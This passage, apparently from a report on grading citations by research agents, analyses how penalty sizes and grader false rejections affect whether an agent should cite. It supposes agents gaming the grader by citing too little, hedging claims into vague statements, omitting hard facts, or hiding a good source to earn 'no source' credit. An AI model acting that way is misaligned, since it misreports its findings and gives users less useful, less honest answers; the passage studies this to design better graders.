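| 15 | −1.88 | 0.04 | 98% |
| 16 | −2.06 | −0.02 | None |

With a penalty of 10, an agent should cite a source only if it is at least 74% sure that the source supports the claim. With a penalty of 16, even a citation that is certain to be good loses points on average, so the best strategy is not to cite.

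Leung and colleagues warn that strict graders could teach models to cite too little or hedge too much, though no experiment has measured this. Deducting points for uncited claims would discourage an agent from removing its citations, but the agent could still omit difficult claims or make them vague. For example, "Chargers may sometimes pay for themselves sooner in cities" is easier to support than a specific payback time, but less useful. Graders could counter this by giving credit for covering specific facts, but only when those facts are supported.

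Reducing false rejections would help more directly. If a second check reversed half of them without approving any bad citations, the loss for good citations would fall from a third to a sixth. Leung and colleagues suggest combining several graders to make the reward less noisy. Goo and colleagues argue that voting doesn't solve the problem, because without human labels nobody can tell whether the majority is too strict or too lenient.

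False rejections also limit how much credit an agent should get for reporting that it found no source. At the minimum penalty, a good citation is worth about two-thirds of its full credit. If reporting no source earned more than that, an agent would score higher by hiding a good source than by citing it.
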